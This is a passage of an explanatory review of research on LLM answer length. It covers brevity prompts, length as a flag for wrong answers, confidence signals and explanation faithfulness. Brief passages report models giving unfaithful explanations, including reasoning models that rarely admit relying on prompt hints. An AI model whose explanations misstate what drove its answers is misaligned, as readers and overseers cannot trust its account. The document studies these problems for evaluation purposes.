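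The lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Renze and Guven compared the two sets of scores as if they came from unrelated questions. This makes small changes harder to detect than comparing the two scores for each question. GPT-4 also got more than half the questions right every time, so brevity could not have raised its score on those.

Nayab, Rossolini and colleagues (2024), in *Concise Thoughts*, tried five word limits on two open models, Llama2-70b and Falcon-40b. The table gives accuracy on two sets of arithmetic word problems, where "no limit" means the prompt only asked the model to think step by step.

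| | No limit | 15 words | 30 words | 45 words | 60 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70b, GSM8K | 36.0% | 31.8% | 37.1% | 38.6% | 39.8% | 41.8% |
| Llama2-70b, SVAMP | 58.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% | 62.3% | 62.3% | 65.0% |
| Falcon-40b, GSM8K | 31.5% | 27.1% | 27.6% | 28.2% | 27.4% | 27.8% |
| Falcon-40b, SVAMP | 45.3% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 43.7% | 50.7% | 46.7% |

A 100-word limit raised Llama2's accuracy on GSM8K by 5.8 points, which is unlikely to be chance with more than 1,300 problems. A 15-word limit lowered it by 4.2 points. Every limit lowered Falcon's accuracy on GSM8K, and Nayab and colleagues suggest that the problems were too complex for a model of its size to solve under a limit. Most limits seemed to help on SVAMP, which is easier, but it has only 300 problems, so differences of five or six points could easily be chance. Every limit improved both models' scores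 on ASDIV, a third and larger set.

The models often exceeded the length limit. When the prompt asked Llama2 for at most 15 words on GSM8K, about 60% of its correct answers were longer than 40 words. (The paper uses "words" and "tokens" interchangeably, so the unit is uncertain.) The table's column headings therefore show the requested limits, and the actual lengths differed less than the headings imply.

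Across the five limits, Llama2's accuracy on GSM8K rose every time the limit was relaxed, so its gain there does not show that the shortest answers are best. A generous limit may have discouraged rambling while leaving room for all the steps, or the extra sentence in the prompt may have helped for some other reason. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations because it did not include a prompt with an unrelated extra sentence.

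All four of these models are long out of date, but the finding that the effect varied with the model, the subject and the tightness of the limit still applies. This finding also agrees with Wang and Reid's controlled rewrites, in which verbose working usually led to slightly more correct answers than concise working with the same steps.

### Explanations cut by up to 90%

If a task needs a certain number of steps, there should be a length below which accuracy drops. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes research by Lee and colleagues, who call this minimum the task's token complexity. Shortening an answer should have little effect on accuracy until the answer falls below that minimum, when accuracy should drop sharply.

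*The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective* (Zahedzadeh and Bahrak, 2026) looked for such a limit in explanations. It used all 2,590 questions of ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options each, in English and in a Persian translation. Seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3.1, answered each question and explained their choice. Each model then had to rewrite its explanation in 10% fewer words, 20% fewer, and so on up to 90% fewer.

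They measured how much each version still conveyed by giving it to a much smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, together with the question and the options. Software first masked option letters and copied option text so that the small model could not read off the answer. The small model assigned a probability to each option. It chose correctly on 71.2% of the English questions with no explanation, and on 85.0% to 90.7% with full explanations, depending on which model had written them.

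Zahedzadeh and Bahrak conclude that explanations can often be shortened considerably and still support the right answer, but that extreme compression lowers accuracy. Their results also show accuracy declining as the limits tighten, so "preserving accuracy" means that moderate cuts reduce it only slightly. At the 90% level, results differed widely between models. Accuracy stayed above 84% with explanations from DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, preserving at least two-thirds of the improvement that their full explanations gave over none. With explanations from Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 3.1, it dropped below 75%, losing about four-fifths of the improvement. Accuracy fell faster in Persian.

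Some of the difference between models may come from how well they kept to the word limit. The study measures compression by the limit in the prompt rather than the length of the output, so a model that wrote 15 words when allowed five would look unusually good at compression. The results for Llama2 suggest that such overruns are common. Masking could also hurt very short explanations more, since a single masked word may be the one that mattered.

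This experiment differs from Hakim's in that each model had already chosen its answer and written a full explanation before being asked for a shorter one. The results therefore concern how much information a short explanation can convey to a reader, in this case another language model. They do not show whether a model required to be brief from the start would choose the right option.

### Questions that rest on a mistake

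Brevity instructions seem most harmful when the question rests on a false premise. Suppose a shopkeeper asks for the filing deadline for a small-business tax refund that doesn't exist. A false answer needs only a date, while a helpful one has to explain that there is no such refund and perhaps which scheme she may be thinking of. If the prompt also includes an instruction to answer in a few words, the date fits the request much better than the explanation.

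Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, used its Phare benchmark to test whether asking for shorter answers affects accuracy (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025). It asked 17 models 876 questions in English, French and Spanish, taken from satirical websites and joke posts but presented as serious. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections. Some prompts were neutral, and others told the model to answer briefly, concisely or in a few words. A reply passed if it did not present the satirical story as fact, as judged by a majority vote of three language models.

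Prompts asking for brief answers significantly lowered the pass rate of 11 of the 17 models. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard's own account of the results, reports the largest drop for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84% to 64%. GPT-4o fell from 74% to 63%, and all three Claude models tested also had significantly lower pass rates. Six models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant change.

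The comparison is not entirely fair because the brief and neutral prompts were apparently tested on different questions. Most models have 446 results under brief prompts and 430 under neutral ones, which add up to the total of 876 questions. If the questions were split at random, however, a 20-point difference is about seven times its standard error, and slightly harder questions in one group could not plausibly explain it.

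The pass rate also differs from accuracy, because the test measures whether models go along with a false story. A reply passes if it says only that the model knows of no such event. A wrong answer to a reasonable question also passes, as long as it isn't the satirical answer. A drop of 20 points on these questions does not imply a similar drop on questions that have a straightforward answer.

Dora's explanation is that an effective rebuttal usually takes more words, so a model told to be brief can only give a short fabrication or an unhelpful refusal. This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it, and the four-word reply "No such plan exists" would pass under Phare's rules. The instruction may instead do harm by implying that a short answer exists and that the model should supply it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the word limit and telling the model that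 it may reply "false premise" where appropriate. If the pass rate recovered, the shortage of words would not have been the main cause.

None of the 17 models produced reasoning traces, and a reasoning model could in principle identify the mistake in its trace and still reply in a few words. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. Reasoning models were better at refuting false claims that a user stated outright, but no better than other models at resisting leading questions and subtle false premises. Newer flagship models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no significant improvement in factuality over their predecessors from 18 months earlier. The paper includes no new comparison of brief and neutral prompts, so it is still unclear how much a brevity instruction reduces the accuracy of these newer models.

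## Using length to flag answers that may be wrong

The length of an answer can help people decide whether to check it, even if telling a model to be brief doesn't make it more accurate. For example, an accounting firm that uses a chatbot to draft replies to tax questions, but has no time to check them all, could check the longest ones first. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many errors the long answers contain and how many correct answers the staff would have to reread to find them.

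### What a flag catches

Suppose the firm has 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and flags every answer above a certain length:

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 180 | 240 | 25% |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 | 5% |
| All answers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Checking 240 answers at random would find about 24 errors, so the flag finds two and a half times as many for the same work. But three out of four flagged answers are right, and 40 errors reach clients unchecked. The flag has an AUROC of 0.70.

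It catches 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Even if these two rates never change, the meaning of a flag depends on how common errors are. If *e* is the share of all answers that are wrong:

P(wrong, if flagged) = 0.6*e* / (0.6*e* + 0.2(1 − *e*))

| Share of all answers that are wrong | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Share of unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
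| 2% | 6% | 1% |
| 10% | 25% | 5% |
| 40% | 67% | 25% |

On easy questions, nearly every flag is a false alarm. On very hard questions, an unflagged answer is wrong as often as a flagged answer was in the original example, so the lack of a flag is not a good reason to trust an answer.

### Choosing and testing a cut-off

The firm first needs several hundred answers that the same model gave to the same kind of question under the same prompt. It should grade them for correctness by a method that ignores length, and set aside any that reached the token limit, since software can detect those without a length flag. It then randomly divides the questions into two parts, keeping all answers to the same question in the same part.

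The first part is for choosing the cut-off. If the staff can check a quarter of all answers, the cut-off is the length that a quarter of the answers exceed. The second part is for counting the four numbers in the first table without changing the cut-off. The 5,000-character threshold for DeepSeek R1 lacked this second step. The step also needs many answers. Half of the 1,000 answers would contain about 50 errors, and if the flag caught 30 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%.

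Before choosing a cut-off, it helps to sort the answers by length, divide them into tenths and calculate each tenth's accuracy. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* for four reasoning models, each of which answered 150 competition maths problems three times. DeepSeek-R1 was right 80% of the time in its shortest tenth, 93% in the third and fourth tenths, and 44% in the longest. The shortest answers may not be the most accurate, although each tenth has only 45 answers and the difference between 80% and 93% is only six answers.

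The published figures also show what would happen if someone flagged the longest fifth of each model's answers:

| Model | Wrong in the longest fifth | Wrong in the rest | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47% | 14% | 46% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62% | 21% | 43% |
| QwQ-32B | 30% | 20% | 27% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 23% | 18% | 25% |

Flagging a fifth of the answers at random would catch 20% of the errors. The length flag catches more than twice as many for the first two models, but hardly any more for Qwen3. Zhai and colleagues suggest that an unusually long trace is a sign of difficulty for R1, whereas QwQ and Qwen3 routinely write long traces. Truncation may also be part of the reason. The researchers set a limit of 8,192 tokens, but it evidently did not restrict Qwen3's reasoning, because the longest tenth of its traces averaged 8,898 words, more than such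 a limit could hold. If the limit did cut off R1's longest traces, some of R1's errors are unfinished answers.

A cut-off in words would not carry over between these models either. A 2,000-word cut-off would flag roughly a fifth of R1's answers and more than half of Qwen3's. The share flagged can also change when a developer updates a model, changes its tokenizer or rewrites the prompt, so the firm should repeat the whole procedure after any such change.

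Althoubi's results show that a warning system can rank a new model's answers well and still need a new cut-off. A formula combining six confidence signals, fitted on Google's Gemma-3 models, ranked answers from another model family, Olmo-3, almost as well as a formula fitted on Olmo-3 itself (AUROCs of 0.837 and 0.870). But its estimates of the probability of being correct were off by 34 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for Olmo-3's own formula. A rule such as "check anything below 80%" would therefore have flagged the wrong number of answers.

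### Open-ended maths and multiple choice

How well length flags wrong answers depends heavily on the task. In September 2026, Althoubi reported the AUROC of shortness as a predictor of correctness for eight models on five benchmarks, with eight answers to each of 1,171 questions. Four of the models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each tested with reasoning on and off. The others were two Olmo-3 reasoning models and two Gemma-3 models without reasoning training. Software graded every answer by exact match, which avoids the bias Santilli and colleagues found in graders that penalise long replies.

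AUROCs ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths, where the model has to produce a number. On multiple choice, they ranged from 0.521, hardly better than guessing, to 0.798.

These results challenge the view of Devic and colleagues that reasoning training is what makes length informative. On MATH500, shortness had an average AUROC of 0.872 in the four reasoning models and 0.878 in the other four. Gemma-3-27B had the highest value, 0.929. Before the analysis, Althoubi had predicted in writing that shortness would be more strongly linked to correctness in the reasoning models.

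The proposed explanation for the conflicting results is a difference in answer format. Devic and colleagues mostly used knowledge questions and multiple choice, where models without reasoning training give replies of similar length. A competition maths problem may need a few lines or several pages of working from any model, so length can vary with difficulty. If this explanation is right, reasoning training matters on knowledge questions because it leads models to write at length.

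The Gemma result is good evidence that a model can have a strong length signal without reasoning training. The role of format is less certain, because all the open-ended benchmarks were in maths while the multiple-choice ones covered science and general knowledge. Giving models the same maths problems with and without answer options would separate the effect of format from that of subject. An open format also doesn't guarantee a strong signal, since shortness was a poor signal on trivia questions in the ordinary Qwen model that Devic and colleagues went on to train. Variation in length seems to matter more than whether the question comes with options.

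Multiple choice has another disadvantage, which is that some right answers are lucky guesses. Nothing in a model's output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, and this limits how high any signal's AUROC can go. Althoubi calculates the limit by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If its accuracy is *a* and the chance of a lucky guess is *c*, the share of questions it knows is *K* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), and

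highest possible AUROC = ( *K* + ½(1 − *K*)*c* ) / *a*

Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6% on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question. By this formula, it knew 18% of the answers and guessed more than half of its correct answers, so no signal could exceed 0.735. Guessing accounts for far fewer of the correct answers on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, so the limit there was at least 0.98 for every model.

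Althoubi also found that length's AUROC fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 when the test moved from MATH500 to the other four benchmarks combined. In six of the eight models, it fell more than the AUROC of agreement between answers or of any other signal compared. But about three-quarters of the questions in those four benchmarks are multiple choice, so the drop may mostly reflect the change of format. The study's highest AUROC, 0.965, came from one of the four, the maths competition AMC.

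Flagging can also use differences in difficulty between questions, which don't help in choosing between attempts at the same question. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) compared only attempts at the same question, using a small reasoning model. Shortness had an AUROC of 0.715 on 200 of the MATH500 problems and 0.636 on school arithmetic.

On some tasks, flagging long answers would pick out the better ones. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) scored models on how well they identified causes and effects in documents. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.50 on the quarter of cases with the shortest reasoning and 0.58 on the quarter with the longest, though the error bars were wide.

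### Confidence signals that mostly measure length

Length is also a useful baseline because more elaborate warning signals sometimes work only by measuring it indirectly. For example, counts of hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" tend to rise with length.

Researchers can remove length from such a signal by predicting each answer's hedge count from its length, subtracting the prediction, and testing what remains. If traces of 4,000 words typically contain 25 hedging words, a trace of that length with 20 scores −5 and one with 35 scores +10. For Qwen3-8B on MATH500, Althoubi found that the hedge count had an AUROC of 0.807 before this correction and 0.474 after it, no better than chance. Length probably also explains the signal from the forking tokens of Devic and colleagues.

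Hedging may carry information beyond length, but its direction can differ between models. Wang found more hedging in wrong traces on visual puzzles even after adjusting for length. But in Gemma-3-12B, the adjustment moved the AUROC from 0.467 to 0.148, far enough below 0.5 to indicate that right answers contained more hedging than their length would predict.

Mallappa found a similar problem in DeepConf, a method that scores a trace by the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. It averages the model's confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average as the score. To compare attempts at the same question, Mallappa removes length with

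remaining score = (*s* − mean *s*) − *b* × (log *L* − mean log *L*)

where *s* is the score, *L* is the length, the means are for that question, and *b* is a single slope fitted across all questions. DeepConf's AUROC fell from 0.585 to 0.486 on MATH500 and from 0.625 to 0.520 on arithmetic. In both cases, length alone had done at least as well as the original score.

Part of the reason is that a model's confidence drifts slowly up and down as it writes, so a longer trace has more chances to drift low. When Mallappa shuffled the confidence values within long traces, which removes the drift but keeps every value, the lowest average fell much less as the trace grew. The study used one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare, so DeepConf may do better with larger models and harder problems.

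*U-Space*, published in October 2026, tests the larger models Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1. On its four benchmarks, the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one. Their lengths still overlapped heavily, so many long traces were right and many short ones wrong. Length had an average AUROC of 0.686, close to that of the invented flag.

The researchers then sorted answers into ten groups of similar length and calculated AUROCs within each group. The AUROC for length fell to 0.524, as expected when answers within a group barely differ in length. TokUR, which adds up uncertainty over all the tokens, dropped from 0.696 to 0.602, while predictive entropy, which averages it, dropped only from 0.673 to 0.658. A version of DeepConf that averages over the whole response also barely fell in this test. This contradicts Mallappa's result less than it seems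 to, because questions with answers of similar length can still differ in difficulty, and a confidence signal may be detecting that difference.

Sorting by length cannot show how extra text affects a confidence estimate, so the researchers also lengthened traces directly. They gave Gemma 4 a set of twenty-four short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and filled its reasoning trace with counting ("1, 2, 3...") for up to 20,000 tokens before the same answer. They checked that the answer remained the model's first choice at every length. Most of the confidence estimates changed even though the question and answer stayed the same.

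Whether the added length made the model look more or less sure depended on whether the measure summed or averaged uncertainty across tokens. Suppose a 100-token trace has an average uncertainty of 0.5 per token, for a total of 50. Adding 900 tokens of predictable counting at 0.01 each raises the total to 59, which makes the model look less sure, but lowers the average to 0.059, which makes it look almost certain. Real reasoning is rarely as predictable as counting, so the effect in practice is probably smaller. Anyone proposing a new confidence signal should still report how well length alone flags wrong answers, and how well the new signal does after controlling for length.

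### Comparing length with stated confidence and agreement

Two other signals that need no access to a model's internal probabilities are its stated confidence and whether its answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) compared both with length for seven reasoning models on three sets of questions, most of them multiple choice.

How well length flagged wrong answers varied by model and by test. Its AUROC ranged from 0.524 for Qwen3-14B to 0.827 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. For Gemini, it fell to 0.635 on graduate-level science and 0.612 on MMLU-Pro, while for Qwen3-14B it rose to 0.736 on the science questions. Stated confidence did better than length in 14 of the 21 combinations of model and test, but it also did poorly in some, including Gemini on BBH, where its AUROC was 0.532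 and length had its best result.

The table gives average AUROCs from both studies. To measure agreement, semantic entropy groups ten answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread across the groups.

| Signal | What it requires | Pandey and colleagues | *U-Space* | *U-Space*, answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One answer | 0.696 | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Stated confidence | One answer, with an extra line in the prompt | 0.745 | – | – |
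| Length and stated confidence | The same | 0.775 | – | – |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | A second request | – | 0.567 | 0.556 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers | 0.741 | 0.678 | 0.660 |

Combining length with stated confidence worked better than either alone, and better than semantic entropy with about a tenth of the computation. Pandey and colleagues instead pair stated confidence with the number of hedging words divided by one plus the number of checking words, such as "verify". This combination averaged 0.790, but its lead over length and stated confidence was not statistically significant.

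They also tested their method as a flag. It accepts any trace with no hedging words, then applies a cut-off to the rest, using averages from 90 unmarked traces per model. The method accepted 71% of answers, and 90% of those were right, compared with about 80% of all answers. These figures imply that it flagged about 63% of the wrong answers and about 21% of the right ones, almost the same rates as the invented flag. Traces without hedging words were right 96% of the time, but they may have been unusually short. Comparing them with an equal number of the shortest traces would show whether the hedging words added any information beyond length.

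Agreement between answers does better than length on open-ended maths. For the four Qwen3 models on MATH500, Althoubi found AUROCs of 0.918 to 0.956 for agreement among eight answers, compared with 0.838 to 0.868 for length. However, agreement requires generating several answers, and it cannot expose a mistake the model makes every time. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes, but their wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match. On GPQA Diamond, two wrong answers by Qwen3-8B matched 77% of the time with reasoning and 65% without it.

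Once a model has generated eight answers to a question, using length or another signal to weight their votes adds very little. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods, one of them based on length, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, only five reached the usual significance threshold, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases.

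Another approach is to discard doubtful attempts before voting. Hassid and colleagues gained a few points by voting among only the first three attempts to finish. Mallappa found no consistent gain from voting among only the best-scoring attempts, whether scored by length or confidence. Capping every attempt at a fixed number of tokens did much worse than making fewer attempts, because it removed long attempts that would have reached the correct answer.

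### When the reasoning is hidden

Most users of commercial reasoning models never see the full trace, so some of these signals are unavailable. DeepConf, for example, needs the probability of each reasoning token, and Pandey and colleagues note that commercial services do not provide these probabilities. A flag based on trace length needs only the number of reasoning tokens. Software developers can often get this count from the usage record, as in OpenAI's example of 1,024 reasoning tokens, and can choose and test a cut-off without reading the trace.

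When a service returns only a summary of the reasoning trace, the summary's length may still be informative. Three of the seven models in *SELFDOUBT* (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) supplied only summaries. Length had an average AUROC of 0.726 for these models and 0.674 for the four with full traces. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that summaries are the better source, but their length was evidently still informative. Summarizing did more harm to signals based on wording. Only seven of Gemini's 775 summaries contained no hedging words, so the rule of accepting an answer when there are no such words was of little use for that model.

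A person using an ordinary chat window may have only the visible reply to go on, and there is some evidence that its length can help flag false answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested signals for detecting false answers to short factual questions, with a language model as the grader. The length of a single answer was competitive with purpose-built detectors. Variation in length across repeated answers was particularly informative, but measuring it requires asking the question several times, and a person who does that could compare what the answers say instead.

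The Gemma-3 results are similar for longer texts. These models have no hidden trace, so all their text was visible, and Gemma-3-27B's 0.929 on MATH500 came from replies averaging about 770 tokens. However, those replies included the model's working, whereas GPT-4's visible replies on the ophthalmology exam mostly justified a choice among options, and the estimated AUROC there was only 0.60.

A reasoning model might write a trace of 2,000 tokens for one tax question and 9,000 for another, abandoning several attempts, and then justify each answer in 120 words. Only a flag based on trace length would separate the two answers. The AUROCs above don't show how often this happens, because the lengths behind them either include the working or come from models that had no separate trace. The firm can test both measures on its own marked answers by recording explanation length and the number of reasoning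 tokens separately and calculating an AUROC for each. If the explanation's AUROC is close to 0.5, the firm should rely on the token count, stated confidence or a second attempt at the question.

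## What a short explanation tells its reader

Suppose the chatbot tells the shopkeeper that she owes $1,240 because the sales tax rate in her state is 6%. The figure may be right or wrong. The explanation is faithful if it names what produced the figure, and unfaithful if, for instance, the model copied last quarter's figure from her message. The explanation also may or may not help her decide whether to trust the figure.

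These properties don't always occur together. If the model used an outdated rate of 6% and the explanation includes that rate, the figure is wrong but the explanation is faithful, and she can find the error by looking up the rate. If the model copied last quarter's figure, which happens to be right, and the explanation omits the copying, the answer is correct but the explanation is unfaithful. Length also affects each property differently. The length of GPT-4's visible replies was only a weak guide to correctness on the ophthalmology exam. A short explanation has room for fewer of the factors behind an answer and gives its reader less to check.

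### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Changing a question slightly can show what drives a model's answer. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) asked 75 models from 13 families questions, then inserted a random adjective or adverb into them and asked again. If the answer changed, the new word evidently mattered, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

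In one question, an older man sweeps the ground while another person enters a building, and the model has to decide whether it follows that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave a 99.8% probability to the option that the text leaves this open. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", it gave 93.8% to the option that he is outdoors. Its new explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. This explanation is short and sounds sensible, but it cannot account for the changed answer, because the man was sweeping the ground in the original version too.

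The simplest score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question, which includes every inserted word, but the reader then can't tell which words mattered. The revised measure therefore also takes into account mentions of words that made no difference. It is the correlation, across inserted words, between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it.

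Suppose researchers insert 1,000 words, one at a time, and 20 of them change the answer:

| Style of explanation | Mentions of the 20 words that mattered | Mentions of the 980 that did not | Simple score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 8 | 49 | 40% | 0.21 |
| Comprehensive | 17 | 392 | 85% | 0.13 |
| Repeats the whole question | 20 | 980 | 100% | None |

For the concise explanations, the correlation between whether a word mattered and whether it was mentioned is (8 × 931 − 12 × 49) / √(20 × 980 × 57 × 943), or 0.21. The numbers under the root are the totals of words that mattered, did not matter, were mentioned and were not mentioned. An explanation that repeats the question mentions every word, so mentions do not vary and no correlation can be calculated.

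Because only 20 of the 1,000 inserted words changed the answer, the correlation favours the concise explanations, even though they leave out 12 of those 20. If 500 had changed it, and the explanations had mentioned each kind of word at the same rates, the comprehensive style would have scored higher, by 0.46 to 0.42. Siegel and colleagues found the same distortion in practice. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct seemed more faithful when they asked for concise explanations, and the effect was strongest on a common-sense test where only 1.4% of the inserted words changed its answer.

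They therefore proposed another measure, F-AUROC, which does not depend on how often the inserted words matter. They prompted each model for explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". For each level, they plotted the share of important words the explanations mentioned against the share of unimportant ones, then measured the area under the outer edge of the points. As with any AUROC, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the invented example, a model that can write both the concise and the comprehensive explanations scores 0.78, while one that writes only the concise ones scores 0.68.

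On this measure, larger models were more faithful than smaller ones in the same family, and more accurate models also tended to be more faithful. Shortening the explanations mostly traded mentions of irrelevant factors for omissions of relevant ones. In the example, 14% of the inserted words mentioned in the concise explanations had changed the answer, compared with 4% for the comprehensive ones. A factor named in a short explanation is therefore more likely to have affected the answer, but a factor's omission is weaker evidence that it had no effect.

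The test checks for the inserted word itself, so it misses synonyms and would count "the colour is irrelevant" as a mention if the inserted word were "colour". It also uses common-sense questions, where the explanation people find most plausible may often be the true one. Siegel and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to cases where people would object to the real reason.

### Faithful explanations and correct answers

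Even if more accurate models give more faithful explanations, an explanation's faithfulness may not be a good guide to whether its answer is correct. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) examined this by mapping which steps in a model's written reasoning logically support which others, then measuring how much the model relied on earlier steps when it predicted each later one. Unfaithfulness is the share of this reliance placed on steps that do not logically support the step being predicted. If 3 of 10 units of reliance are on such steps, the score is 0.3.

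They also measured inefficiency, the share of reliance placed on steps that do not lead to the answer. Short reasoning can be inefficient if it relies heavily on a dead end, and long reasoning can be efficient if its asides have little effect. On maths problems and questions that require several facts, inefficiency and unfaithfulness had weak or inconsistent links with correctness, but unfaithfulness was consistently associated with greater uncertainty about the answer.

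A long explanation can still leave out what influenced the model's answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of when models depend on their written reasoning, reports that in earlier work by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models that relied on hints in the prompt said so less than 20% of the time.

### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

Longer explanations can make readers more confident in a model's answer without making them better at judging whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in experiments with 301 people in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Participants read each question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version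 of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

In the main test of length, 179 people each judged 40 answers. The models had justified the same answers at three lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The third version had about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", and gave no reasons. Each length also came with three levels of expressed confidence. Different participants saw different versions for the same question, so differences between lengths could not be due to the question's difficulty or the answer's correctness.

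People were more confident in answers with long explanations than short ones, and more confident with short explanations than with none. Steyvers and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence for each difference with a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are with and without a real difference. The factor was 25 for the difference between long and short explanations, and over 100 for the difference between short explanations and none.

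But the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence ratings had an average AUROC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word statements. The Bayes factor for this comparison was 0.23, so the data were about four times as probable if there was no difference than if there was one. This is consistent with the rise in confidence, because adding ten points to every rating would not change the AUROC.

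These AUROCs are low partly because the researchers assigned the expressions of confidence without regard to the model's actual confidence, so "I am sure" was no guide to correctness. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, readers reached 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers' ratings better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. A few accurate words about confidence may therefore be more useful than another paragraph of justification.

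Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and an accountant might find errors in a long explanation that they would miss. But expert graders may share lay readers' preference for longer explanations.

### An experiment with medium-length explanations

A medium length might be best for catching errors if nine words offer nothing to check and 150 are tiring to read. Friedman, Wang and colleagues found some support for this in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (March 2026). They asked 24 people to judge GPT-5's responses to 15 critical-thinking questions. Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the final conclusion and left the reasoning intact. They divided the responses, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length.

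| Length of response | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses rejected (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 25% (13% to 42%) |
| Medium | 81% | 54% (36% to 71%) |
| Long | 80% | 31% (17% to 49%) |

People were most likely to notice that a response was wrong when it was of medium length. But the confidence intervals are wide and overlap, and there were only seven wrong responses across the three groups, so a typical group had two or three. One error that was unusually easy to spot could have produced most of the advantage. The statistical model accounted for differences between questions, but seven questions are too few to estimate those differences well. It did not account for differences between participants, so the intervals may be too narrow.

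Unlike Steyvers and colleagues, Friedman and colleagues did not present the same question at several lengths, so apparent effects of length could come from the difficulty or type of question. The errors were also unusual in that the reasoning pointed to the opposite conclusion, so a reader could catch them by noticing the contradiction. One participant wrote that the breakdown seemed fine until "a switch at the end". A model's own mistakes often occur within the reasoning, and the conclusion follows from them. The experiment is a reason to run a larger test, with many errors each written at all three lengths, but it can't establish that medium-length explanations are best.

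### Contradictions and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied contradictions that models produce on their own and other features that readers respond to. They had 308 people each answer eight two-choice questions with help from a fictitious chatbot that was right half the time. Some of its replies gave only an answer, and others added an explanation of up to 180 words, three links to sources, or both.

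| Added to the answer | Agreed when the chatbot was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed so often with wrong answers because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a link.

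Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Readers given only a "yes" would not have seen the contradiction. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was none, so there is little evidence that a contradictory explanation is better than no explanation. The three questions with contradictory explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

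Detail therefore helps when it exposes a mistake and can do harm when it makes a mistake look well supported. One remedy is to include the case against the answer. Palod and colleagues tried this with 125 people, who each judged eight answers to hard science and maths problems, half of them wrong:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
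| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

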